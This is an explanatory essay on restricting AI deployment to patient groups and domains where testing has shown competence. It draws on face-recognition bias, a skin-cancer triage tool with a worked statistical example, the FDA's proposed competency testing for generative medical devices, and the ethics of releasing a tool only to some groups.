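# Restricting AI deployment to populations and domains where competence is demonstrated

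## Limiting a model to where it works: terms and a running example

Restricting deployment to demonstrated competence means letting an AI model act only for the people, inputs, tasks and settings where tests have shown that it works, and giving everything else to a person or another system. Hospitals do this with software that reads scans and photographs, and makers of self-driving cars do it when they limit a car to certain roads and weather. A model's permitted use is the set of people, inputs, tasks and settings for which it may act. A carve-out is a group or domain removed from the permitted use.

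Bioethicists who write about medical AI call the practice selective deployment. *Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which developers withhold an algorithm from groups that are scarce in its training data, because its performance on them may be poor or unpredictable. But scarcity is only a warning sign. A model can perform well on a group with little training data and badly on one with plenty, so the evidence that counts is its test performance on each group.

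### What an average leaves out

UK police use face-recognition software from Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of that software with 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. The software returns a face as a possible match only if its similarity score reaches the match threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, the software found the right person in 99.0% of the searches where that person was in the gallery. When the person was not in the gallery, it returned somebody else's face in 2.7% of searches.

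Those numbers look good overall, but the second varies widely by group. The false-match rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The figure for Black subjects is an average of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

An overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the test, so it changes when the mix of people changes. The laboratory had recruited far more Black and Asian volunteers than a random sample of the population would contain. Weighting its group rates by the census shares for England and Wales lowers the overall false-match rate from 2.7% to about 0.7%, even though the rate for each group stays the same.

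Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches in every group, but the software then missed more true matches, finding 97.9% of them for Asian subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about lost leads. The share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office says that trained officers check every match by eye, and it has bought a replacement algorithm.

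A model's failures can depend on the task as well as the person. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of it. The researchers ran 960 interactions, Medical Economics reported. The tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies, and a doctor's visit when home care would have been enough in nearly 65% of non-urgent cases. It did best on cases of intermediate urgency. It also did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but worse where the danger was less obvious. This makes a limit hard to write, because "not for emergencies" doesn't help a patient who is asking the tool whether they are having an emergency. A limit has to use something that people or software can recognise before the model answers,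 such as the patient's age.

Sometimes a model does badly on a group that nobody has named. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spot enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and got 87% accuracy overall. When they split the test images by recorded facts such as age, race, other illnesses and camera angle, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. They then used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 clusters by their visual features and the model's own predictions, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. Some of that wider spread comes from using the predictions to form the clusters. The worst cluster consisted largely of images on which the model had predicted an enlarged heart, so false alarms were bound to be concentrated there. But the recorded facts only partly explained several clusters and did not explain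 one at all, and two clusters with similar recorded profiles differed in accuracy by six percentage points.

Buyers often have only a product's average performance to judge it by. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 validation studies of radiology products, and only 77 reported both patient numbers and results for at least one demographic group.

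### Too weak or too capable

Developers also restrict models to prevent misuse, which is a separate subject from restricting them for lack of demonstrated competence. For example, a company whose model can write working attacks on computer networks may offer it only to vetted security teams, because the model is good at the job and would be just as good at it for a criminal.

The quickest way to tell a competence limit from a misuse limit is to ask how a better test result would change it. Evidence that a skin-cancer tool works on children is a reason to allow its use on them, whereas evidence that a hacking model works better than its makers thought is a reason to keep more people from using it. A competence limit protects the patient whose mole the tool might misread, while a misuse limit protects third parties from the user. A general chat model may well need both, but the evidence for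 one doesn't help in setting the other.

### Limits fixed in advance and refusals case by case

A hospital can restrict an AI tool in advance, by excluding groups such as children, or case by case, by letting the tool decline a particular photograph. Both happen with Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM), which hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) use to sort referrals for suspected skin cancer. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed DERM's first three months at a hospital department in north-west England. The tool was not used for patients under 18, for lesions on the genitals, mucous membranes, palms or soles, or for lesions obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. Of the 1,230 lesions that did reach the tool, 208 went to a dermatologist because the image was unsuitable for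 it to analyse, a problem that rules about age or body site would not have caught.

The fixed limit has softer versions. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use, recommends DERM for adults during a three-year period of evidence gathering, and asks for a healthcare professional to review its results for people with black or brown skin. The tool still runs for those patients, but its result isn't final.

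Machine-learning researchers call case-by-case restriction a reject option, or abstention, because the model can decline a case instead of answering. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) splits such a system into a predictor, which produces the answer, and a rejector, which determines whether the system answers. Passing a declined case to a person or another system is called deferral. The survey gives two reasons to decline a case. It may be ambiguous, meaning the available information does not settle the answer, or unfamiliar, meaning it is too unlike anything in the training data.

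Fixed limits are needed because real rejectors can only estimate when the predictor will be wrong. With a perfect rejector, every child and every toenail could go to the tool, and it would decline exactly the cases it was about to get wrong. But such a rejector would have to know the right answer to every case. Goetz and colleagues warn that the estimate can fail in the same places as the model, which are the places where patients most need it. For example, there is no assurance that a rejector tuned on adult skin will work on a child's. They advise against relying on such methods alone in medium- and high-risk clinical work.

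Fixed limits shut out many cases that the model would have got right. They also do nothing about a blurred photograph of an eligible patient, or about a group that the records do not fully identify, like some of the clusters in the X-ray study. A working system therefore needs both fixed limits for groups and domains without adequate evidence and the reject option for bad cases within the groups and domains that remain.

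### Measures and labels

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on decision models that can decline to answer, defines coverage as the share of inputs that the model answers and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. DERM suggested a diagnosis for 1,022 of the 1,230 lesions in the hospital study, a coverage of 83%. Coverage depends on which inputs the denominator includes. NICE cites company data in which about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were not eligible for DERM, so coverage of all referrals would be a good deal lower than coverage of those that reach the tool.

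Selective risk alone can make a system look better than it is. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse* that a system can satisfy a guarantee about its errors by declining nearly every case. Operators who are paying for automation therefore set a coverage floor, the minimum share of cases they want handled automatically. A performance floor is the minimum result, fixed before testing, that a model must show in a group before it may act there. The two floors can conflict, in which case someone has to lower one of them or leave the tool switched off.

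Test results also become less reliable over time and in new settings. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use. A new camera or a new kind of patient can cause it. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled 18 studies, found that accuracy dropped substantially in community clinics and on smartphone pictures. Engineers of automated vehicles deal with the problem by stating an operational design domain, which is the set of road, weather, speed and other conditions they designed the system to work in.

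Drug labels supply four more terms. An indication is a use that the label names and for which the maker has shown that the product works. Any other use is off-label. Indications can be narrow. NICE was assessing tools for triaging urgent referrals, and it left out a second skin tool, Moleanalyzer pro, because that tool is intended to inform decisions about biopsying pigmented lesions. A contraindication is a situation in which nobody should use the product because the known risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. "Not established" is the label's wording for a group in which evidence is missing or too thin. A tool that nobody has tried on children would be labelled "not established" for them, not contraindicated, because there is no evidence that it is either harmful or safe.

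Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures have been taken. In the hospital study, dermatologists double-checked lesions that DERM had called benign and found four cancers. A hospital that dropped this double-check would accept such misses as part of its residual risk.

### The running example

Suppose a hospital network receives 10,000 skin-lesion referrals a year. Dermatologists spend an average of 10 minutes on each, or about 1,667 hours a year in total. A vendor offers an AI tool and promises that it will cut their time to 1 minute per referral. If that held for every referral, the network would save 1,500 hours a year.

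The network sorts each referral into exactly one of four groups, so a lesion under a nail goes in the last group whatever the patient's skin tone. The vendor's test results for lesions that proved to be cancer are as follows.

| Group | Referrals a year | Cancers in the test | Cancers the tool found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with lighter skin | 7,000 | 400 | 388 (97%) |
| Adults with darker skin | 1,500 | 12 | 12 (100%) |
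| Children | 500 | not tested | no result |
| Lesions under nails or on mucous membranes | 1,000 | 30 | 24 (80%) |

With the groups combined, the tool found 424 of 442 cancers, or 95.9%. Marketing material would use this figure, but nine in ten of the 442 cancers came from the first group.

The example's numbers are invented, but DERM has the same gaps. It is for people aged 18 or over, its exclusions include mucosal lesions and lesions involving nails, and NICE found that most of the evidence came from people with white skin. In one of the main DERM studies 1% of participants had black skin, and in another none did. The invented network has a higher share of patients with darker skin than a typical NHS hospital. *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, a guide from the vendor, Skin Analytics, puts the share of patients rerouted to a clinician because of skin tone at 2–4%, compared with 15%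 of referrals in the example.

The network's managers must first decide what result each group has to reach, and whether a test with 12 cancers in it can show that. Then they choose between waiting, releasing the tool to everyone and releasing it to some, and write the limits in a form that a nurse or a booking system can apply. Within those limits, the tool needs a way to decline cases, and the managers need to know when that mechanism will fail. They then have to enforce the limits in the working product, count how many of the 1,500 hours are left, and decide who bears the remaining risk. Finally, they need a procedure for widening, narrowing or withdrawing the permitted use as results come in.

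## Showing competence group by group

To use a model only where it performs well, a hospital has to test it separately for each group it might serve. The hospital lists the groups and domains, sets a minimum performance level for each, runs the tests, and deploys only for the groups where the model meets the minimum. The difficulty is that the groups that most need separate evidence usually have the fewest cases.

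### Drawing the groups and fixing the floor

A group's definition includes more than the patient. The skin tool in the running example can err more or less often when the camera, the clinic or the purpose of the photograph changes. So the list covers people (adults, children), inputs (a sharp close-up, a photograph of a whole arm), equipment, task, setting and the kind of user. Good results when trained nurses photograph moles in a hospital do not show that the tool works when patients photograph their own moles at home.

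The network in the example sets its floor at 95% sensitivity, so the tool must find at least 95 of every 100 cancers. The network also needs a limit on false alarms, since a tool that called every lesion cancer would have perfect sensitivity but save no time. Benign lesions are plentiful enough that a test can usually settle the false-alarm rate, but the scarcity of cancers makes it harder to show that the tool meets the sensitivity floor.

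Managers should write the floor down before anyone sees a result. A vendor who already knows that the tool found 80% of cancers under nails can easily argue that 75% is enough. UK police chiefs quickly retreated from a stricter face-recognition threshold, which suggests how strong the pressure to loosen a limit becomes once it has drawbacks.

The network also has to decide how confident it must be that a group meets the floor. A tool that finds 19 of 20 cancers has an observed sensitivity of 95%, but its true sensitivity could easily be 85%. The network therefore requires a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, which is the true sensitivity at which a result at least as good as the one observed would occur in only 5% of tests. A group passes if its bound is at least 95%. This threshold is the share of cancers the tool must find and is unrelated to the 95% confidence level.

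### How many cancers a group needs

The tool found all 12 cancers in adults with darker skin. If its true sensitivity is s, its chance of finding all 12 is s¹². Setting s¹² equal to 0.05 gives s ≈ 0.78, so the lower bound is about 78%. A tool that misses 22% of cancers would still find all 12 about one time in 20.

The same reasoning gives the smallest test that could pass. With n cancers and no misses, the bound reaches 95% only if 0.95ⁿ is 0.05 or less. This means n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95, or about 58.4, so a group needs 59 cancers, all of them found.

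When the tool misses some, the calculation adds up the chances of every result at least as good. For m misses among n cancers, the bound is the value of s that solves

Σ C(n, i) (1 − s)ⁱ sⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to m,

where C(n, i) counts the ways of choosing which i cancers the tool missed. One miss raises the requirement from 59 cancers to 93, and two misses raise it to 124. The upper bound in the table below comes from the mirror-image calculation, and is the highest sensitivity the result leaves plausible.

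| Group | Cancers found | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result against a 95% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with lighter skin | 388 of 400 | 95.2% | 98.3% | Passes |
| Adults with darker skin | 12 of 12 | 78% | 100% | Not established |
| Children | not tested | none | none | Not established |
| Nails and mucous membranes | 24 of 30 | 64% | 91% | Fails |

Adults with lighter skin pass narrowly. One more missed cancer would have put their bound at 94.9%. Of the three groups that stay closed, only for lesions under nails and on mucous membranes did the test produce evidence against the tool. If the tool's true sensitivity were 95%, it would miss six or more cancers out of 30 in only about one test in 300. More testing would probably confirm this failure, but it could well open the group with darker skin.

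Pooling the groups could have misled the network in either direction. The combined result of 424 out of 442 has a lower bound of 94.0%, so the tool would have failed a single test on everyone and been kept out of the 7,000 referrals a year where it has been shown to work. If the combined result had been slightly better, the tool would have passed and been cleared for nail lesions too.

Testing on only 59 cancers, the minimum, is a poor plan because a test that small mostly keeps good tools out. A tool with a true sensitivity of 99% would find all 59 only 55% of the time, and one at 97% only 17% of the time. Even with 400 cancers, a tool at 97% has a little under a 60% chance of passing, and the network would need somewhat more than 600 to raise that to 80%.

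The time needed to gather the evidence depends on how common the disease is in each group. If 2% of the 1,500 yearly referrals with darker skin proved to be cancer, the network would have 30 cases a year and reach the 59 it needs in about two years. If one in 1,000 of the children's referrals proved to be cancer, it would have one case every two years and need more than a century to reach 59. For children, the evidence would have to come from many hospitals pooling their cases or from another kind of study.

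### Many groups, few cases

The 5% error rate applies to each test, so the chance of wrongly passing at least one group grows with the number of groups. If a network tests 20 groups and the tool is just below the floor in all of them, on average one group passes by luck, and the chance that at least one does is 64%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each test has an error rate of 0.25%, and a tool that detects every cancer in a test needs at least 117 cancers to pass, instead of 59. Applied to the three tested groups in the example, the correction lowers the bound for lighter skin from 95.2% to about 94.6%, which is below the floor, so no group passes.

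Whether the network should correct for testing many groups depends on the claim it is making. A patient with darker skin faces the risk that the network wrongly opened the AI to her group, and testing children as well doesn't increase that risk. The correction matters more when someone is looking for passes, such as a vendor who splits one dataset into 40 groups and advertises the ones that passed. Fixing the list of groups in advance and publishing the failures alongside the passes removes most of that problem. Testing each passing group again on new cases would remove more of it.

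Overlapping groups are harder to test, because every patient has an age, a sex, a skin tone and a lesion site. Two sexes, four age bands, three skin tones and five body sites make 120 combinations. At 59 cancers each, the network would have to detect 7,080 cancers without a miss. The vendor's test had 442, an average of fewer than four per combination. Broad groups are more practical to test because they require fewer cancers, but their results can hide differences between the combinations within them, as the face-recognition result for Black subjects hid the gap between men and women.

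When there is little data on a small group, statisticians can estimate a tool's sensitivity for that group partly from larger groups that resemble it. This narrows the uncertainty only by assuming that the groups are alike, which is what the test was meant to check. A more defensible compromise is to set minimum performance levels for a few groups where there is a specific reason to expect problems, such as people with darker skin when a tool was trained mostly on lighter skin, and then to search the remaining results for unexpected clusters of errors.

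### What hospitals have tested so far

In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies published between January 2015 and February 2025. They argue that developers should define a minimum acceptable level of performance for every subgroup in advance, and that missing it should block deployment for that subgroup. The usual practice is to mention the weak result afterwards as a limitation.

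None of the 23 studies set a minimum performance level for subgroups in advance. Only one reported subgroup performance as the reviewers recommend. It tested a model for predicting severe COVID-19 at 12 hospitals in a single health system, and gave results with confidence intervals by gender and by race and ethnicity. No study systematically compared performance across income, insurance or deprivation. Only 16% tested their model on data from outside the place where it was built. The review covers studies only up to early 2025 and includes no generative language models, so later evaluations may be better.

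Saleem and colleagues also ask for calibration by subgroup, because the most common measure of performance can hide the failure that a floor is meant to catch. That measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Because it measures only ranking, it can be the same for two groups even when the model gives everyone in one group scores that are too low. If the hospital acts on scores above a single cut-off, it will miss more disease in that group. A floor should therefore apply to the errors the tool makes at the cut-off the hospital will use.

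### The FDA's competency proposal

Unlike the skin tool, a chatbot that answers any medical question has no obvious list of groups to test. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices in the United States, set out how it might evaluate such products in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, MedTech Dive reported. Testing has traditionally relied on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative devices.

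The paper sorts software functions by risk along two axes. The first is the activity the software performs, which has four levels. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists them as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a health professional supervising, and fully autonomous. Scoring a patient's risk of a future heart attack is non-directive, while telling a patient to go to an emergency department is action-directing. The boundaries between levels are not sharp. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that a conversation can start with general information and become more directive. The second axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A skin tool that gives a dermatologist a score would rank well below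 one that discharges patients on its own, even if both ran the same model.

Evidence would then come from what the agency calls a competency-based approach, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. It has two parts, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* likens to board exams and supervised practice. The first part is benchmarking, which involves no patients. Developers would run the device through reusable tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and generalizability, and of multi-step planning if the device carries out tasks by itself. They would test the finished product that patients or doctors will use, not the underlying language model.

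Clinical confirmation follows, because a benchmark can miss problems with users, workflow and patient populations. There are five methods, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* ranks them by increasing rigour:

- retrospective evaluation on real patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a live clinic but nobody acts on its output
- standardised patient interactions
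- clinicians judging the outputs
- prospective studies

Not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment is the natural choice for the skin network. The tool would read every referral, including children's, while dermatologists kept making the decisions, so the number of cancers would grow towards 59 without exposing anyone to the tool's mistakes.

The FDA is still asking what the standard should be. It suggests comparing many devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. The standard affects which groups a tool can be used for. Suppose dermatologists find 96% of cancers on lighter skin and 88% on darker skin. A minimum set by the median dermatologist would allow a tool that finds 90% on darker skin, since it beats the available care. A fixed minimum of 95% would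 reject the tool and leave those patients with doctors who miss more cancers. But the relative minimum also accepts the existing gap between the groups. A network could reasonably choose either, provided it chooses before the test and says which.

The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, through repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of sampled outputs and checks for declining performance. Lenz notes that the FDA has already offered this trade in its guidance on weighing benefits against risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. In the running example, allowing the tool to be used on darker skin because it detected 12 cancers out of 12 would mean accepting that its sensitivity might be as low as 78%, and relying on monitoring to detect the problem if it is. That works only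 if somebody re-examines the lesions that the tool classified as benign. Otherwise, a missed cancer doesn't show up as an error until the patient returns, perhaps to another hospital.

The FDA's discussion paper is not binding. The agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and it proposes no change in policy. It contains 26 questions, and *GenAI*, from the regulatory affairs society RAPS, reports that it drew more than 500 comments. Some comments address matters other than competence testing. For example, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked for developers to be held accountable for safety and performance. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the agency published its first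 discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

The legal basis is unsettled. The FDA says the paper does not address whether the agency's existing powers cover the paper's ideas. Lenz thinks that testing before a product reaches the market fits existing processes, but that monitoring it afterwards may need new authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so a product that qualifies the way a doctor does fits neither system clearly.

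The paper also gives no pass mark, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to set floors. A developer could follow the whole outline, from benchmark to prospective study, and still not know what score counts as competent. Device makers normally derive acceptance criteria from a written specification of what the product must do. Lenz objects that the paper never explains how to write that specification for a device whose outputs vary and whose model keeps changing, and argues that it should have done so before discussing risk and test methods. Covington adds that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each region of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

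The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the word "competency" itself. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the agency to drop broad claims of competence and test the specific tasks a device will perform, identifying where it works reliably, where it doesn't and what remains uncertain. The Chamber represents device makers, among others, and has an interest in narrow tests, but it is right on this point. An exam works for doctors because someone who can answer a sample of questions about the heart usually understands the rest of the subject. The evidence gives much less reason to expect this of AI models. A single competence score would have hidden the difference between ChatGPT Health's results on textbook emergencies and on less obvious ones.

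### The user belongs in the test

The best evidence that benchmarks can mislead comes from a randomised trial led from Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four arms and gave them up to two scenarios. Participants in three arms used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and those in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each arm produced 600 responses.

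When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

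Bean and colleagues found that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, compared with 94.7% when it was given the full scenario. Many participants had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

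Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the score was above 80% while the success rate among real users was below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which was better than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. If developers use language models instead of human actors for the standardised patient interactions on the FDA's list of methods, they may be measuring how well two models interact with each other.

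Nobody in the trial was ill, and the three models tested are now more than two years old. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking about symptoms a patient forgot to mention. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains would reach real users. The later evaluation of ChatGPT Health doesn't show whether they would, because the researchers ran those interactions themselves. A stronger model could get fuller information from users by asking better questions, yet users could still choose a wrong answer when it gives them several that include the right one.

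Medical training doesn't guarantee that doctors will get good results from a language model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a trial with 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone. Experience within the profession also matters. In a study of 12 emergency departments reviewed by Saleem and colleagues, less experienced clinicians had more difficulty interpreting a model's output.

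The FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. It raises a similar question about generalists using tools in place of specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA not to presume higher risk merely because the user is a patient, and to consider what checks exist between the output and any action. That argument is fair for a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment, but weak for one that tells people whether to call an ambulance, because the only check is the judgment of a user like those tested in the Oxford trial.

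A permitted use therefore has to specify who the users are, and the test has to include them. This makes the shortage of data worse. The Oxford trial was large, but it had only about 60 responses for each model and scenario. If a model had to show with statistical confidence that it was at least 95% accurate in each scenario, a single wrong answer in 60 would have disqualified it.

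## Choosing between waiting, releasing to all and releasing to some

In the running example, the tool passed for adults with lighter skin and failed for lesions under nails and on mucous membranes. There was too little evidence to judge the other two groups. The network could wait until the tool works for every group (delayed deployment), switch it on for everybody because it works for most (expedited deployment), or switch it on only where it performs well (selective deployment). *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) gave the options these names and argued that selective deployment is sometimes the right choice.

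### The breast cancer model and the skin app

An easier case is a model that predicts how breast cancer patients will fare under different treatments. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built it on data from almost a million women and released it for women only. In the United States, one man has breast cancer for every 100 women who do, and clinical trials include very few men. Men also differ in their hormones and in how the disease presents, so what a model learns from women may not hold for them.

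Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the women-only release in four steps. First, women with breast cancer need help as soon as possible. Second, men are no worse off when women get the model, because men's care stays the same. Third, releasing it to men based on sparse data could have led to the wrong treatment for them, and mixing in that data might have made the model worse for women. Fourth, waiting would have denied many women a large benefit for the sake of equality with a few men. A hospital can most easily undermine the second step, for example by cutting the staff who look after the excluded patients.

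Melanoma in people with dark skin looks like a similar case. About 30 light-skinned Americans have melanoma for every dark-skinned one, and data on dark skin is scarce. In 2020 Google scientists published a model that could diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Only 46 of its 16,530 training samples, and one of its 4,146 validation samples, showed the darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin. The model covered 26 conditions, so for many of them it had no example on the darkest skin.

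The model became the basis of an app, DermAssist. Google (2021) announced that it had fine-tuned the app's model on around 65,000 images and case records, and that the app had an EU safety mark as a Class I device, a type that makers certify themselves. As of 2024 there was no public data on how well the app worked in use. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask, as a hypothetical, whether Google should have released the app only to light-skinned users if it helped them and harmed dark-skinned users.

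Past injustice makes this harder to answer than the breast cancer case. Dark-skinned patients have had less access to health care and have taken part in less research, partly because researchers have abused their trust. The gap in the data is therefore partly a result of earlier wrongs, and a tool for light skin alone would add to the advantage of people who already get better care. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that withholding the app from dark-skinned patients differs from turning them away from an emergency room. A hospital can admit everyone by changing its policy, but nobody can build an accurate model without the data. They admit that the distinction is blurred, since the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to collect it, and they suspect that Google could have afforded to do so.

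Their answer to the remaining unfairness comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose Priority View gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The extra weight is limited, so a large enough benefit to better-off people can still win. They would let light-skinned patients have the app first, but they attach duties to the exclusion:

- Developers should tell excluded patients why they are excluded and when that should change.
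- Developers should urgently collect the missing data, with public money if companies truly can't pay for it.
- Health services should make it easier and cheaper for excluded patients to see a clinician, and train clinicians to assess them better.
- Regulators should check that there is a scientific reason for the staged release, and that the developer keeps to its timetable.

Without the last of these, a company could sell a version for the majority and make vague promises to everyone else.

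Vandersluis and Savulescu also concede that a tool can be less accurate for one group than for others and still benefit that group. They think Google may have tuned DermAssist to raise many false alarms on dark skin. If those alarms brought more people to a specialist and to effective treatment, the app may have helped dark-skinned users on balance, despite the needless worry and expense. In that case they would release it to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group. So the relevant comparison is between a group's results with the tool and its results without it, rather than between two groups' results.

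This argument for exclusion is weak because it relies on the harm that inclusion would do, and a developer with only one validation image from a group doesn't know whether inclusion would harm that group. Most excluded groups would be more accurately labeled "not established".

### Counting missed cancers

The running example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose 3% of lesions are cancers and dermatologists working alone find 90% of them. The 7,000 lighter-skin referrals then include 210 cancers, and the 1,000 nail and mucous-membrane referrals include 30. The tool's test results were 97% for the first group and 80% for the second.

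| Option | Missed, lighter skin | Missed, nails and mucous membranes | Total missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Release to all | 6.3 | 6 | 12.3 |
| Release to some | 6.3 | 3 | 9.3 |

Compared with waiting, releasing to all roughly halves total misses but adds three in the smaller group, doubling the misses there. Managers who looked only at the total would prefer it to waiting. Selective release avoids the three extra misses without adding any in the larger group.

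The gain for lighter skin is well supported. Even at the lower confidence bound of 95.2%, the tool would miss about 10 cancers, half as many as the dermatologists. The loss for nail lesions is less certain, because the upper bound of 91% is slightly better than the dermatologists' result. The test gives much stronger evidence that the tool falls short of the 95% floor than that it is worse than existing care.

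The table also assumes that every cancer the tool flags is eventually diagnosed, which is reasonable if flagged lesions go straight to biopsy. But if a dermatologist reviews the photograph first and wrongly dismisses 10% of the flagged cancers, the network finds only 87.3% of cancers on lighter skin and misses about 27. It would then do worse with the tool than without it.

Each year of waiting means about 15 missed cancers in the lighter-skin group, and the length of the wait depends on the group that takes longest to test. The network could collect 59 nail and mucous-membrane cancers in about two years, but about 29 cancers would be missed in that time. If it waited for enough cancers in children, it might never switch the tool on.

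### The case for waiting, and levelling down

Waiting gives both groups an equal chance of having a cancer found, because dermatologists miss 10% in each. Selective release lowers the miss rate to 3% in one group and leaves it at 10% in the other. Waiting is therefore fairer if fairness means only an equal chance of detection, but it finds no more cancers under a nail than selective release does. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making some people worse off for the sake of equality without benefiting anyone else.

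Common methods for making models fair can make one group worse off without helping another. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers first relabel some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with those whose low-risk label the model was least confident about. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Eventually there are too many false alarms to continue, and a gap remains. Many fairness methods then close the gap by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low, which leaves more white patients undiagnosed and doesn't help any Black patients.

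Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits on income and credit data, and found that both reached parity partly by lowering the better-served group's results. Experts at a 2024 symposium warned that correcting a medical model for several characteristics at once can leave it too weak to be of clinical use to anyone (*Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health*, 2025).

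The better argument for waiting is that it puts pressure on people who can fix the problem. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while the state's courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. The county made everyone worse off for a while to speed up equal treatment. Developers could likewise hold back a model that serves the majority well, so that a hospital or company eager to use it has a reason to pay for the missing data. That reason weakens once the largest group of customers has a working product.

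But couples who wait for a licence can usually marry later, while a missed melanoma may be fatal. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves consider levelling down generally inappropriate in cancer screening, where finding more cancers in one group takes nothing from another. A regulator can also apply pressure without withholding the tool from everyone. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) lets hospitals use DERM on condition that its maker gathers evidence, particularly on black and brown skin, and confirms every year that the work is on track. Otherwise NICE may withdraw the guidance, though this becomes harder as hospitals come to depend on the tool.

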